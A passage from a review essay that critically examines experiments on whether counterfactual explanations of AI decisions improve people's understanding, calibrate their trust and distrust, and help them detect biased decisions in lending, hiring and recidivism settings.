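The second experiment changed only the question. Participants imagined that the details described themselves, and said whether they would be prepared to drive, or to handle the chemical. A decision counted as "accurate" if it agreed with the app. This time, people who had read counterfactuals were somewhat more accurate than those who had read causal explanations. The researchers argue that this is because people ordinarily use counterfactual thoughts to plan their own actions. In their account, a counterfactual makes people hold two possibilities in mind, what happened and what might have happened, and the extra effort helps when the decision is their own.

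The counterfactual group was about 15 percentage points more accurate than the causal group in safe cases, but about 8 points less accurate in unsafe cases, where a mistake meant driving when it was dangerous. The only choices were to go ahead or not, so the counterfactual group chose to drive more often in both kinds of case. In signal detection terms, much of the difference between the groups looks like a lower threshold for driving, with a smaller gain in telling safe cases from unsafe ones.

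A shift like that might not appear when people predict an app's decision about a stranger, because the decision doesn't affect them. This could explain why the first experiment found no difference.

The researchers interpret the split differently. They think an explanation works best when it mentions a bad outcome. A counterfactual does this for a driver under the limit ("he would have been over the limit if..."), and a causal statement does it for a driver over the limit. But participants read explanations of both safe and unsafe cases before deciding about new ones, and it is hard to see why the wording of those explanations would help with only one kind of new case. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023), in *For Better or Worse*, are also cautious, noting that the benefit of mentioning a worse outcome was an incidental finding and that it is unclear how far the first part of the experiment carried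 over to the second.

### Feeding aliens

By then, the same team had built a different kind of test in response to mixed findings. *Let's go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2023) cites the SafeLimit result and a 2022 experiment by Dai and colleagues, in which people did equally well at prediction and diagnosis whether they were given counterfactuals or plain descriptions. The team suspected that the format of most experiments was part of the problem, because people passively study examples that somebody else has chosen.

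In the Alien Zoo, players choose what to feed a pack of aliens. There are five plants and a meal can include up to six leaves of each, which makes 16,807 possible meals. A model decides how much the pack grows or shrinks. In the harder version of the game, growth rises with the amount of the second plant, up to five leaves, but only if the meal also has one or two leaves of the fourth plant and at least four of the fifth. Players don't know this rule and have 12 rounds to work it out. Every second round, they review their last two meals. Some players also see a counterfactual for each meal, a similar meal that would have given a better result.

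The effect was large. In the harder version, with 39 players in the analysis, everyone without counterfactuals ended with two aliens, the lowest number the game allows. Players with counterfactuals improved steadily and were reliably ahead from the ninth round. In a simpler version with 43 players, where the fifth plant no longer mattered, players with counterfactuals were ahead from the fifth round.

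But a player who copies the meal suggested by a counterfactual will do better in the next round without understanding anything about alien diets, and players in the other group have no such meal to copy. The researchers also asked players afterwards which plants mattered, with weaker results. In the harder version, players with counterfactuals classified an average of 3.0 of the five plants correctly when asked which were relevant, against 1.9 for the others. In the simpler version, the averages were 3.2 and 3.0, which is not a reliable difference, although the gap in game performance was still wide.

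*For Better or Worse* helps to distinguish understanding how the model works from copying its suggestions. In April 2023 Kuhl and colleagues recruited 161 players for the simpler version and analysed data from 158. One group saw upward counterfactuals (meals that would have given a better result), another saw downward ones (meals that would have given a worse result), a third saw one of each, and a fourth saw none. A downward counterfactual can show how the model works just as well as an upward one, but players have no reason to copy it.

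Players with upward counterfactuals clearly did best, followed by those with one of each. Players with downward counterfactuals did no better than players with none. We would expect this pattern if players benefited mainly from having a better meal to copy. Kuhl and colleagues prefer a motivational account, in which advice about doing better suits people who are trying to do better. The upward group did learn something, since it classified 6.6 out of 10 plants correctly over two questions, compared with 5.2 for the downward group. The group without counterfactuals scored 6.7, but that score excludes many of its members, who had answered that they didn't know.

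Players' ratings of the feedback again did not match their results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the upward group rated its quality at 0.756 on average, and players who had received no explanation rated it at 0.760.

The direction of a counterfactual matters for scrutiny because refused applicants normally get upward counterfactuals, while accepted applicants could only get downward ones. If people learn little from downward counterfactuals, explanations sent to accepted applicants may do little to show them that they benefited from an unfair rule.

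*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* used an earlier version of the game, in November 2021, to test whether counterfactuals should be plausible. All 100 players received counterfactuals. For half of them the computer found the closest meal with a better result, and for the other half it had to choose from meals in the model's training data. Among the 74 players who passed the quality checks, the first group did better, though the difference was reliable only in the last two rounds. The researchers had expected the second group to do better because it would see what realistic meals look like. The two groups gave their explanations similar ratings.

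This is probably because a meal from the training data tends to differ more from what the player chose, so the player has more to take in. The result doesn't show that lenders can ignore plausibility. The researchers point out that newcomers to an alien world have no idea what is normal there, whereas loan applicants already know, for example, that people don't have negative debts.

### Ranges of values

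A single counterfactual income shows an applicant what the system would decide at that income only. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* whether people learn more from a range. Suppose an AI has valued a house with 120 square metres of living space. A point counterfactual might show that the AI would have valued the house at 50,000 less if it had 95 square metres. An interval counterfactual might show that the same lower valuation applies to any size from 90 to 100 square metres.

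The experiment, which ran in early 2025, had 236 participants and a model that had learned prices from data on Dutch houses. It assigned each person to one of four groups, which received no explanation, feature importance scores from SHAP, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. (The abstract describes the design as within-subjects, meaning that every participant tries every condition, but the methods section makes clear that each person saw only one kind of explanation.) Everyone then did three tasks:

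- For 20 houses they saw the AI's valuation and any explanation, and estimated the true price.
- For another 20 they saw only the facts about the house, and estimated both the true price and the AI's valuation. The answers and any explanation came afterwards.
- For a final 30 they chose whether to let the AI set the price or do it themselves, with a chance of winning a gift card that depended on accuracy.

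In the second task, forward simulation, no group was reliably better than any other at predicting the AI's decisions. People who had seen 20 explanations, and up to 20 more as they went along, did no better than those who had seen none.

On the first task, the interval group's price estimates were closer to the truth than those of the group without explanations, and the difference just met the usual standard for reliability. The point group narrowly missed that standard (p = .079), and the feature importance group missed it by more. Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are clearly superior to the other explanations, but their results don't support this, because the kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. The estimated benefits of intervals and points were also similar, at 0.164 and 0.123 in units of roughly one standard deviation.

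The first task may not measure how well people understand the model, although Röber and colleagues treat it as a test of this. Participants could see the AI's valuation, which was fairly good, so someone who stayed close to it would have done well without understanding the model.

The third task suggests that this may be part of the reason. When all the facts about a house were visible, the interval group handed the decision to the AI more often than the group without explanations did, but the point and feature importance groups did not. With three of the ten facts hidden, most people in every group chose the AI and the difference disappeared. People generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves, so relying more on the AI probably helped on average. However, the experimenters did not vary the AI's accuracy, and they acknowledge that this leaves open whether the extra trust was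 warranted.

So the later experiment does not confirm Warren and colleagues' 2022 finding that ordinary point counterfactuals were better than no explanation. But its task was different, because predicting a price is harder than choosing between "over" and "under", and the trend for the estimates of true price was at least in the same direction.

### More control over the explanation

If a single counterfactual teaches people little, perhaps they should be able to ask for more and choose which inputs may change. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Bove and colleagues in which people understood a loan decision better after exploring several counterfactuals than after seeing one.

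Their own laboratory experiment, in Karlsruhe, tested the effect of letting people control the search for counterfactuals. The 64 participants had half an hour to work out which of five features, labelled only A to E, affected an outcome F. They could press a button to get ten counterfactuals for any of ten cases, as often as they liked. One group could use sliders to make the search avoid or favour changes to a feature, or exclude the feature altogether. The computer set the sliders at random for a second group, and a third group had no sliders.

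People who controlled the sliders explored about twice as much as those without sliders, but they did not learn more. On a ten-point test of which features mattered, what the outcome would be in new cases and what change would reverse an outcome, they averaged 7.4, compared with 7.7 both for people given random settings and for people without sliders. Controlling the sliders made the work more demanding and more frustrating than having no sliders. It also left people less sure that they understood, rating their understanding at 3.0 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for people without sliders.

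One part of this test measured whether participants knew which features mattered, which is close to what an applicant would need to know to discover a district penalty. All three groups did fairly well on it, scoring between 3.5 and 4.0 out of 5. But every group had counterfactuals, so the result doesn't show that counterfactuals helped. The participants were also not very typical non-experts, since Kölmel and colleagues recruited students of technical subjects, nearly half of them in computer science, and 16 of the 64 described their knowledge of AI as profound. If sliders frustrated these students, sliders are unlikely to suit the average loan applicant.

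### When the app is wrong

The remaining two SafeLimit experiments from 2023 come closest to testing scrutiny, because the app was always wrong in both. The researchers reversed every verdict and changed the explanations to match, so the app might treat drinking less as a reason for being over the limit. One group of participants predicted the app's verdicts in new cases, and another said what they would do themselves.

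People who saw the alcohol version agreed with the app in 42% of cases when predicting and 43% when deciding for themselves. Those who saw the chemical version agreed in 52% and 53% of cases, about what guessing would give. People also found the explanations much less helpful when they were about alcohol. Counterfactual and causal explanations did not differ reliably on any of these measures.

A forward simulation score of 42% is a failure, but these people were behaving sensibly. They had seen an app give absurd answers about alcohol and still expected alcohol to make people drunk. With chemicals, they had nothing to check the explanations against. The score therefore penalises the people who were best placed to object, and training that raised it would have taught them to expect absurd answers.

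The participants' low ratings are only indirect evidence that they noticed wrong verdicts, because nobody asked them to point any out. An app that is always wrong is also easier to catch than one that is occasionally wrong. Warren and colleagues report that in the diabetes experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, people tended to follow the system even when its advice was wrong.

All of these experiments also gave people many chances to learn. SafeLimit users read 16 or 40 explanations, and Alien Zoo players saw up to 12 counterfactuals about meals they had chosen themselves. These participants were in something like the position of a judge who sees ratings from the same system every week, whereas a refused applicant gets a single explanation of one decision.

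## Do explanations reduce distrust, and should they?

Explanations often raise people's ratings of trust in an AI system, but the effect is usually small and some experiments find none. Whether they reduce distrust is much less clear, because few researchers have measured it separately. People are right to distrust a system that is inaccurate or unfair, and an explanation that reduces their distrust of such a system harms them.

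### Is distrust just a lack of trust?

Most researchers borrow their definition of trust from Lee and See, who studied how people use automation. By this definition, people trust a system if they expect it to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. This makes trust an attitude, distinct from the behaviour of relying on the system.

Some researchers place trust and distrust at opposite ends of a single scale, so that any gain in trust is a loss of distrust. Others think the two can rise and fall independently. On the second view, a loan applicant might believe that the bank's software is good at predicting who repays, and also suspect that the bank uses it against people like them. Someone who has never thought about the software would have little trust or distrust in it.

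Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, trace the second view to the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. He thought that trust and distrust both help people cope with complexity. People who trust disregard possible bad outcomes and go ahead, while people who distrust dwell on those outcomes and take precautions. If Luhmann is right, a loan applicant who distrusts the AI has more reason to check the income figure on their file than one who merely lacks trust in it, because checking is a precaution.

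### What the questionnaires measure

Researchers nearly always measure trust by questionnaire. The most popular is the Jian scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automation in general. Seven of its twelve statements express trust and five express distrust. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) prints an adapted version, in which "This explanation is reliable" is a trust item and "This explanation is misleading" is a distrust item. Because these items are about the explanation rather than the AI, a person could score highly for trust while thinking the AI is useless.

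Jian and colleagues found that people who agreed with the trust items tended to disagree with the distrust items, and concluded that the scale measured one thing. Many researchers therefore reverse the distrust ratings and average all twelve items, while others average the trust and distrust items separately.

Combining trust and distrust items into one score can change the result, as an invented example shows. Suppose people answer on a scale from 1 to 7. Without an explanation, they average 3 on the trust items and 4 on the distrust items. With an explanation, they average 5 on both. Combining the items requires reversing the distrust ratings, so 4 stays 4 and 5 becomes 3, and the combined score rises from 3.4 to 4.2. A researcher who reported only that score would correctly conclude that the explanation had increased trust, but would miss that it had also increased distrust.

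Scharowski and colleagues tested whether combining the ratings is justified. In an online experiment, 1,485 people watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rated the systems on the Jian scale. The researchers then examined which answers rose and fell together. A model with one dimension fitted the answers poorly, and only a model with separate dimensions for trust and distrust fitted acceptably. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of how researchers measure trust, cites a similar 2008 result for ordinary automation.

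This is good evidence against the combined score, but it doesn't settle whether distrust is a separate attitude from trust. People often respond differently to unfavourable statements than to favourable ones, whatever the subject, and this alone can make the five distrust items look like a separate dimension. Explanations that changed trust but not distrust, or the reverse, would be stronger evidence that the two are separate.

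The other common questionnaire in this field is the Hoffman scale, from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018). They thought a trust scale could, at a minimum, ask whether people trust the machine's outputs and whether they would follow its advice, but neither question is about distrust. Only one of the full scale's eight items, about being wary of the system, is unfavourable, so we can learn very little about distrust from a higher total.

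Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that only 6% of papers on how people interact with AI measure distrust.

### Three experiments on counterfactuals and trust

*Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest rise in trust. Its counterfactuals were unusual because they explained a model's confidence rather than its decision. In one example, a model predicted that a 63-year-old service worker earned less than $50,000, with a confidence score of 57.8%. Had the person been a manager, the model would have made the same prediction with a score of only 30.1%.

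The 180 participants were American crowd workers. Half worked with this income model and half with a model that predicted which employees would resign. Within each half, 30 people saw counterfactuals in a table, 30 saw a graph of how the confidence score changed with one feature, and 30 saw no explanation. Everyone answered ten questions by picking which of three people the model would be most confident about, and then filled in a trust scale from Hoffman and colleagues.

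With both models, people who saw counterfactuals answered more questions correctly and trusted the model more than people who saw no explanation. The differences were fairly large and statistically significant (p < .005). This is encouraging because understanding improved along with trust.

However, the group without explanations saw the model's predictions but not its confidence scores, and then had to guess which score was highest. They gained one point for a right answer and lost two for a wrong one, though they could say that they didn't have enough information. Being quizzed on something they couldn't know was frustrating, and may well have lowered their opinion of the system. The explanations also revealed the confidence scores, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the benefit came from the counterfactuals.

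Experiments with other kinds of counterfactual have mostly found no rise in trust. Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, studied symptom checkers, which are apps that ask about a person's symptoms and suggest what may be wrong. They showed 750 people in the UK a three-minute video of a chatbot that diagnosed either migraine or temporal arteritis, a rare disease that also causes head pain. The chatbot then gave one of three explanations or none:

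- the symptoms that most influenced the diagnosis
- the number of people with the same symptoms who had received that diagnosis (8,217)
- a counterfactual, for example that it would have suggested migraine if the person's scalp and jaw had not hurt.

Participants answered 12 questions about whether they had faith in the app, would rely on it, were satisfied with the explanation and understood it. Their answers did not differ reliably between the four conditions for either migraine (P = .65) or temporal arteritis (P = .09). Woodcock and colleagues still conclude that the type of explanation matters for temporal arteritis, the less familiar disease. P = .09 is weak support for that conclusion, particularly since neither faith (P = .27) nor comprehension (P = .11) differed reliably when they tested each separately.

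The study's design may have hidden a real effect. For ethical reasons, the participants were healthy people watching someone else's consultation. They therefore had nothing to lose, and trust as Lee and See define it hardly arises without that risk. Someone with a frightening headache might care much more about the explanation.

In *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) had students who knew little about AI play a variant of the alien-feeding game. The analysis included 70 of the 101 participants. Of these, 24 had no explanations. After a failed attempt, the other 46 could press a help button to get a counterfactual, which either DiCE or the team's own method, UFCE, produced within limits the player had set.

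Players with counterfactuals learned to feed their alien better and were better at naming the plants that mattered. But the three groups reported similar trust in the system's predictions (p = .951).

The abstract nonetheless reports that UFCE's explanations improve trust. The evidence is a comparison of UFCE with DiCE, based on questions about the suggestions rather than the system. On a five-point scale, UFCE players were more confident in the suggestions than DiCE players (3.9 against 3.6) and felt less unsafe relying on them (2.1 against 2.9), but were not reliably less wary of them. These differences may help a designer choose between the two methods, but they don't show that either is better than no explanation.

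The questions about feeling unsafe or wary come closest, in these three experiments, to a separate measure of distrust. Suffian and colleagues asked them only of players who had received explanations, so the answers have no comparison group. The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate effect on trust in the system.

These null results match those of Warren and colleagues, whose participants did not trust a drink-driving app reliably more when it gave counterfactual explanations than when it gave only its verdict.

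### The pooled evidence

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies of explanations in general. The average correlation between explainability and trust was about 0.195, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in explainability would therefore account for about 4% of the differences in trust. Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in the abstract but weak in the main text, and "weak" is more accurate.

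The studies' results also vary widely around the average, and about 78% of that variation reflects real differences rather than chance. Atf and Lewis's figures imply that the true correlation in a new setting could plausibly be anything from about zero to just under 0.4. This fits the experiments on counterfactuals, where one found a strong effect and others found none.

A pooled correlation can't show whether the extra trust was deserved, because it would be the same if explanations had raised trust in good and bad systems alike.

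### Letters from the authorities

A much larger experiment measured perceived fairness, which differs from distrust but is close to what a refused applicant cares about. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) recruited a sample of 4,250 people that matched the German population in age, gender and education. Participants read about three requests to public authorities: an asylum seeker's request to move nearer to his sister, a mother's request for a bilingual daycare place, and a graduate's application for a master's degree. They then read the decision and rated its fairness from 1 to 7.

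Some participants read a letter signed by an official, while others read one stating that the decision was fully automated. The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. In the daycare case, the least informative letter stated only that the authority had followed "the applicable regulations". Another gave the general rule that places depend on the capacity of the chosen centres. The counterfactual letter gave this rule and added that the mother could have been offered a place if she had considered centres further from home. The causal letter gave the rule and added that her chosen centres were full.

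The table shows how much each letter raised the fairness rating compared with a letter that gave no reasons.

| Reasons in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" only | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| General rule and counterfactual | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| General rule and cause | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Counterfactuals clearly made automated decisions seem fairer, but they had no advantage over plain causal statements, since the small overall difference between the two could easily be due to chance. In the daycare case, people rated the causal letter as fairer. This is understandable, since saying the centres are full is a better excuse than telling people they should have looked further away.

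Each participant saw only one style of letter, as a real applicant normally would. That may matter because Binns and colleagues, whom Henning and Langenbach cite, found in 2018 that the style of an explanation affected people's sense of justice mainly when the same person saw several styles.

### Do empty or false reasons work too?

If worthless explanations raise people's ratings, then a rise in ratings is no evidence that anybody has understood anything.

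The "applicable regulations" letter is worthless in this sense, because every authority is supposed to follow the regulations and saying so tells the reader nothing about the case. It still raised the perceived fairness of automated decisions by 0.30, about a quarter of the counterfactual letter's effect. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which justifications with no information in them had an effect on trust comparable to that of real explanations.

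Henning and Langenbach's participants did respond to content, since they rated the letters with specific reasons much higher than the empty one. But the researchers had invented all the letters, and participants had no way to check whether the nearby centres really were full. A false claim about the centres would have read the same as a true one.

Spillner and colleagues tested false reasons directly. They asked 80 people to guess whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last in the contest. Participants then saw predictions from a sham AI that was right half the time, and could change their answers. For 40 participants, each prediction came with a fluent explanation that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

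People who saw these bogus explanations reported more trust in the AI than those who saw none (a median of −0.22 versus −0.55, on a scale from −2 to 2). But they were more pessimistic about its chances of predicting the next winner, and no more inclined to follow it. Seven of them changed at least one answer to match the AI's, compared with ten in the other group.

This experiment is too small to establish that people said they trusted the AI more while acting as if they trusted it less. Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, and Spillner and colleagues found no statistically reliable differences in people's willingness to switch or in their opinions of the AI.

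Some explanations praised the singer's delivery, and no participant remarked on this, although the researchers had told them that the AI knew only the artist, the country and the lyrics. Of the 23 people who commented on the explanations, most found them at least somewhat plausible, and only one noticed that they contradicted each other.

In Le and colleagues' experiment, people's scores on the prediction questions also improved, which a placebo could not have achieved. They were therefore not necessarily responding to explanations with no useful content. But studies that ask people to rate their trust should also test their understanding, and preferably include a group that receives a worthless explanation. Without such a group, researchers can't tell whether people are responding to the information or just to being given a reason.

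### The case for reducing distrust

People who want explanations to reduce distrust usually have in mind a useful system that can't help if people ignore it. For example, Woodcock and colleagues point out that symptom checkers could direct people with minor complaints away from overstretched doctors and give advice to people who live far from a clinic.

Henning and Langenbach make a similar case for public administration. People tend to rate an automated decision as less fair than a human one, and may reject an algorithm even when they can see that it performs better. Officials who expect this reaction may decide against a tool that would make fairer and more accurate decisions. People are also less likely to comply with a procedure they think is unfair. Specific reasons seem to help. Automated decisions scored 0.21 points below human ones with counterfactuals, and about half a point or more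 below them with an empty reason or none.

The argument is sound if the distrust is unwarranted, but the experiments don't show that it is. Henning and Langenbach told participants nothing about how accurate or fair the automated system was. The same letters would presumably have narrowed the gap just as much if the system had been inaccurate or unfair. Woodcock and colleagues acknowledge that no symptom checker app is always right, so a patient would be wrong to trust one completely.

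They also observe that the app's provider wants an explanation to persuade the patient to follow the advice, whereas the patient wants to know what is causing the headache. An explanation could persuade the patient without identifying the cause.

Outright refusal may also be rarer than the argument assumes. Only 64 of Woodcock and colleagues' 750 participants said they would never use such an app, and about half said they would use one where they now search Google. The participants were healthy and were answering a hypothetical question online, so the true refusal rate could be higher.

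### The case for keeping some distrust

Peters and Visser (2023) argue in *The Importance of Distrust in AI* that the field has the wrong aim. Even the best systems make mistakes, so Peters and Visser want people to trust a system enough to use it and have enough "healthy" distrust to question it.

They argue that these two attitudes prevent different errors. More trust makes people more willing to rely on a system, which helps if they have been ignoring good advice. But being less willing to rely on it is not enough to avoid following bad advice, because people also have to be able to identify reasons not to rely on it in the case at hand. Peters and Visser add that explanations sometimes fail to raise trust because they reveal real faults. An experimenter who hoped for higher trust would record this as a failure, even though the explanation had correctly revealed those faults.

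*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) argues that people can also have good reason to distrust a system that makes no mistakes. A system may work exactly as its owner intends and still operate against the interests of the person it affects, and better engineering won't remove that person's reason to distrust it.

The lender's district rule illustrates their point. Suppose that people in district D do default slightly more often, so the penalty improves the lender's predictions. An applicant who distrusts the lender because of the penalty objects to being penalised for their neighbours' defaults, and isn't mistaken about the lender's accuracy. Psychologists who study trust between people say that it depends on the other party's good will and principles as well as their competence, and a lender can be highly competent but lack good will and principles.

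### Calibration

Both positions can accept the goal that researchers call calibration, which means that people trust a system as much as it deserves. To meet this goal, explanations should raise trust in sound systems and distrust in unsound ones. Scharowski and colleagues trace this formulation to Jacovi and colleagues, who thought it a more precise aim for explainable AI than increasing trust.

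A true explanation can increase or reduce distrust, and both are compatible with calibration. An applicant told "with £5,000 more income, you would have got the loan" may be reassured, while one told "if you had lived outside D, you would have got the loan" should become more suspicious. Both statements are true of the same refusal, so the lender can influence the applicant's distrust by choosing which one to give.

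In an essay on why explanations often fail to raise trust, Atf and Lewis borrow a distinction between "trust enforcement", which means presenting selected facts to create a favourable impression, and "trust empowerment", which means giving people all the information they need and letting them decide. A single counterfactual is always a selection, so whether it empowers people depends on who selects it and why. Researchers have shown that explanations can lead people to trust even a biased model.

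Distrust also has limits as an aim. In signal detection terms, an applicant who is suspicious of everything the lender does has only lowered their threshold for objecting. Peters and Visser describe an ability to identify reasons not to rely on a system, which is closer to d′, the ability to tell wrong decisions from right ones. Distrust might improve that ability indirectly if it prompts people to check their file or ask for a second explanation, but it might also just make them angry.

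To find out whether explanations calibrate trust, an experimenter would have to give some people a trustworthy system and others an untrustworthy one, with and without explanations, and measure trust and distrust separately. None of the experiments described here did this. Scharowski and colleagues showed people both kinds of system, but to test a questionnaire rather than an explanation. Le, Woodcock, Suffian, and Henning and Langenbach compared explanations but did not vary whether the system deserved trust. Röber and colleagues did not vary this either when they measured reliance on house valuations.

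## Do counterfactual explanations help people notice wrong or biased decisions?

A counterfactual explanation can help people notice an unfair decision if it mentions the unfair reason. It is much less likely to reveal a bias that appears only across many decisions. In some experiments with an AI that gives some wrong advice, explanations mainly changed how willing people were to follow the AI, and only a few weak results suggest that people got better at telling its good advice from its bad.

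### A hiring assistant with a preference

In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) asked people to act as hiring managers and analysed the answers of 294 participants. For each vacancy, participants saw two candidates' photographs and their ratings for experience, education, references and soft skills, then chose one candidate. They made 20 choices alone, then 20 with recommendations from an AI assistant, then 20 more alone.

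The assistant was really a simple rule that favoured one gender. In 14 of the 20 pairs, a man competed with a woman. In these pairs, the assistant always recommended the man to some participants and always recommended the woman to the others. When both candidates were the same gender, it recommended the one with the higher total score. About half the participants (152) saw a counterfactual with each recommendation, for example that the assistant would have recommended candidate B if B's education had been better.

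Kuhl and Bush later asked whether people had noticed anything about the assistant. Only eight mentioned a systematic bias. Another 51 guessed at how the assistant chose, suggesting, for instance, that it gave extra weight to education or preferred the candidate on the left.

We can learn little about counterfactuals from these eight people, because Kuhl and Bush don't report how many of them had seen any. Even if all eight had, they would be only 5% of the people who saw counterfactuals, so a large benefit is unlikely. The question was also open and optional, and about a third of participants wrote nothing of substance, so some may have noticed the preference without reporting it. Asking directly whether the assistant favoured men or women would catch these people, but it would also suggest the preference to people who hadn't noticed it. Counting those false alarms would require a comparison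 group with an unbiased assistant, which this experiment didn't have.

The counterfactuals could not have revealed the rule, because they mentioned only qualifications, while gender appeared only in the photographs. When a man competed with a woman, the counterfactuals were also false, since the assistant would have rejected candidate B however good B's education was. Only changing B's gender would have reversed the recommendation. The experiment therefore tested how people respond to explanations that leave out a bias. This is still useful to know, because an employer that bars protected features from the search for counterfactuals will also give explanations that leave out the bias.

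People mostly followed the assistant's suggestions, with or without explanations. Average agreement ranged from 63% to 75% across the groups. Counterfactuals did not reliably change agreement (p = .123) or trust in the assistant (p = .382).

### After the assistant had gone

The explanations did seem to affect people's later choices. Kuhl and Bush compared the choices people made alone before and after using the assistant, counting only pairs in which a man and a woman had equal total scores. Only 130 participants had such pairs in both rounds. Those who had seen recommendations without explanations shifted towards the gender the assistant had favoured, while those who had seen counterfactuals shifted away from it. The difference between these shifts was statistically significant (p = .003).

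Kuhl and Bush call this a reversal. They suggest that the counterfactuals may have made people dimly aware of the bias, so that they overcompensated. The statistical test supports a weaker claim, that counterfactuals changed the effect of the biased advice. It doesn't establish that people who saw counterfactuals moved away from the favoured gender rather than staying where they were. Each group had only 31 to 37 people, so the result also needs repeating.

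A manager who starts to prefer women because an assistant preferred men has not become better at judging candidates, so even a real reversal would not count as detection. In signal detection terms, the manager's threshold has moved, but their sensitivity (d′) may not have changed.

### Why one case seldom reveals a pattern

Participants were unlikely to detect the assistant's bias from a single pair, because the favoured candidate was always better in at least one respect, which could seem to justify the recommendation. The bias was visible only in how often the assistant chose each gender across pairs. An assistant equally likely to pick a man or a woman would choose the same gender in all of the first six mixed-gender pairs only one time in 32, and in all 14 only one time in 8,192. Anyone who kept count would therefore have had good reason to suspect bias after about six pairs.

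But people need a reason to tally decisions by gender rather than by education or position on the screen. A series of counterfactuals about education and references encourages them to tally by those factors instead. A job applicant sees only one decision, so they can't find a pattern this way.

The difficulty remains even when explanations are true and the search can change any feature. Suppose the lender subtracts ten points from everyone in district D and approves final scores of at least 50. An applicant in D who ends up with 45 would have got the loan in another district, so a counterfactual can reveal the penalty. The penalty also counted against an applicant in D who ends up with 25, but changing the district alone would not have changed that decision.

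Even when a model is biased, few of its counterfactual explanations may reveal it. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) trained a simple model on records from Broward County, Florida, to predict which defendants would reoffend. All else being equal, the model rated African American defendants as riskier than white ones. But changing a defendant's race reversed the prediction in 23 test cases and left it the same in 992, so for about 98% of these defendants, no counterfactual that changed race alone could have exposed the bias. For the rest, a counterfactual could prove that the model used race, but not show how many other people this affected.

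### When the explanation mentions race

In 2018, Dodge and colleagues recruited 160 American crowd workers to rate the fairness of predictions about six defendants on a scale from 1 to 7. Half of the participants saw predictions from a model that relied on race for two of the six defendants, and half saw predictions from a version of it trained on data with most of the racial bias removed. Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals and feature importance. The counterfactuals covered every feature that could reverse the prediction on its own, so they mentioned race whenever it was decisive.

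People rated race-dependent predictions as less fair than the others, and the gap was wider with counterfactuals than with feature importance (p = .02). General suspicion of the software can't easily explain the wider gap, because it would have lowered the ratings of both kinds of prediction. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that counterfactuals help people tell unfair decisions from fair ones, although the overall test across the four kinds of explanation fell just short of statistical significance.

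The explanation itself revealed the bias, though. Once participants read that a defendant would have had a low-risk prediction if he had been white, they only had to object. A third of the participants thought it fair to use race or were neutral about it, and the counterfactuals did not trouble them in the same way. Dodge and colleagues found this difference after their first analysis had failed to show that counterfactuals were especially revealing about the biased model, so it needs confirming. Participants also saw race-dependent cases far more often than they would in practice, two in six rather than about one in 44.

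A counterfactual about an innocuous factor can even reassure people about a biased model. One participant who saw counterfactuals from the biased model wrote that the rationale was "so basic (no prior offenses) that it has to be fair". Another, who saw feature importance for the adjusted model, noted more or less correctly that the model didn't discriminate by race. For a model this simple, feature importance includes the weight of race for every defendant, so it can reveal a general rule even in cases the rule didn't decide.

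### Risk scores before trial

Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, gave people a better chance to see a pattern. Their 559 American crowd workers each looked at 30 real defendants and estimated the risk that each would commit another crime before trial. Some worked alone, some saw a model's risk score, and some saw the score with an explanation. The counterfactual explanations were either "diverse", which could change any of the model's six inputs, or "selective", which could change only age, earlier convictions and the seriousness of the charge.

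The model did not use race, but it could still be unfair by wrongly rating Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. A counterfactual about one defendant can't show this disparity, because it only appears across many defendants. People who saw counterfactuals did not judge the model's fairness accurately. Only those who saw full lists of feature importance gave lower fairness ratings when the disparity in their own 30 cases was larger. People who saw diverse counterfactuals were the only group to rate the model's accuracy in line with how accurate it had been.

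These findings are weak evidence that each kind of explanation suits a different job. Each finding comes from one group out of five, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not test whether that group differed from the others. With so many tests, one or two positive results could be luck.

Some participants corrected for a bias that they had assumed rather than observed. One assumed the algorithm would be racist, so they tended to lower its scores for African American defendants. Another thought that similar defendants of different races had received quite different scores, but race itself can't have been the cause because the model wasn't given it. In every group, participants set their scores further below the model's for Black defendants than for white ones. This difference was largest among participants shown diverse counterfactuals (0.59) and smallest among those shown a score without an explanation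 (0.15).

Diverse counterfactuals look more promising for spotting individual errors. Where the model had wrongly predicted a crime or failed to predict one, people who saw these counterfactuals made better estimates than people who saw only the score. No other explanation had this effect. But across all 30 cases, the counterfactual group's estimates were no better, averaging 0.75 against 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the group probably did worse where the model was right. We would expect this pattern if the counterfactuals simply made people less inclined to follow the score.

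### Advice about insulin

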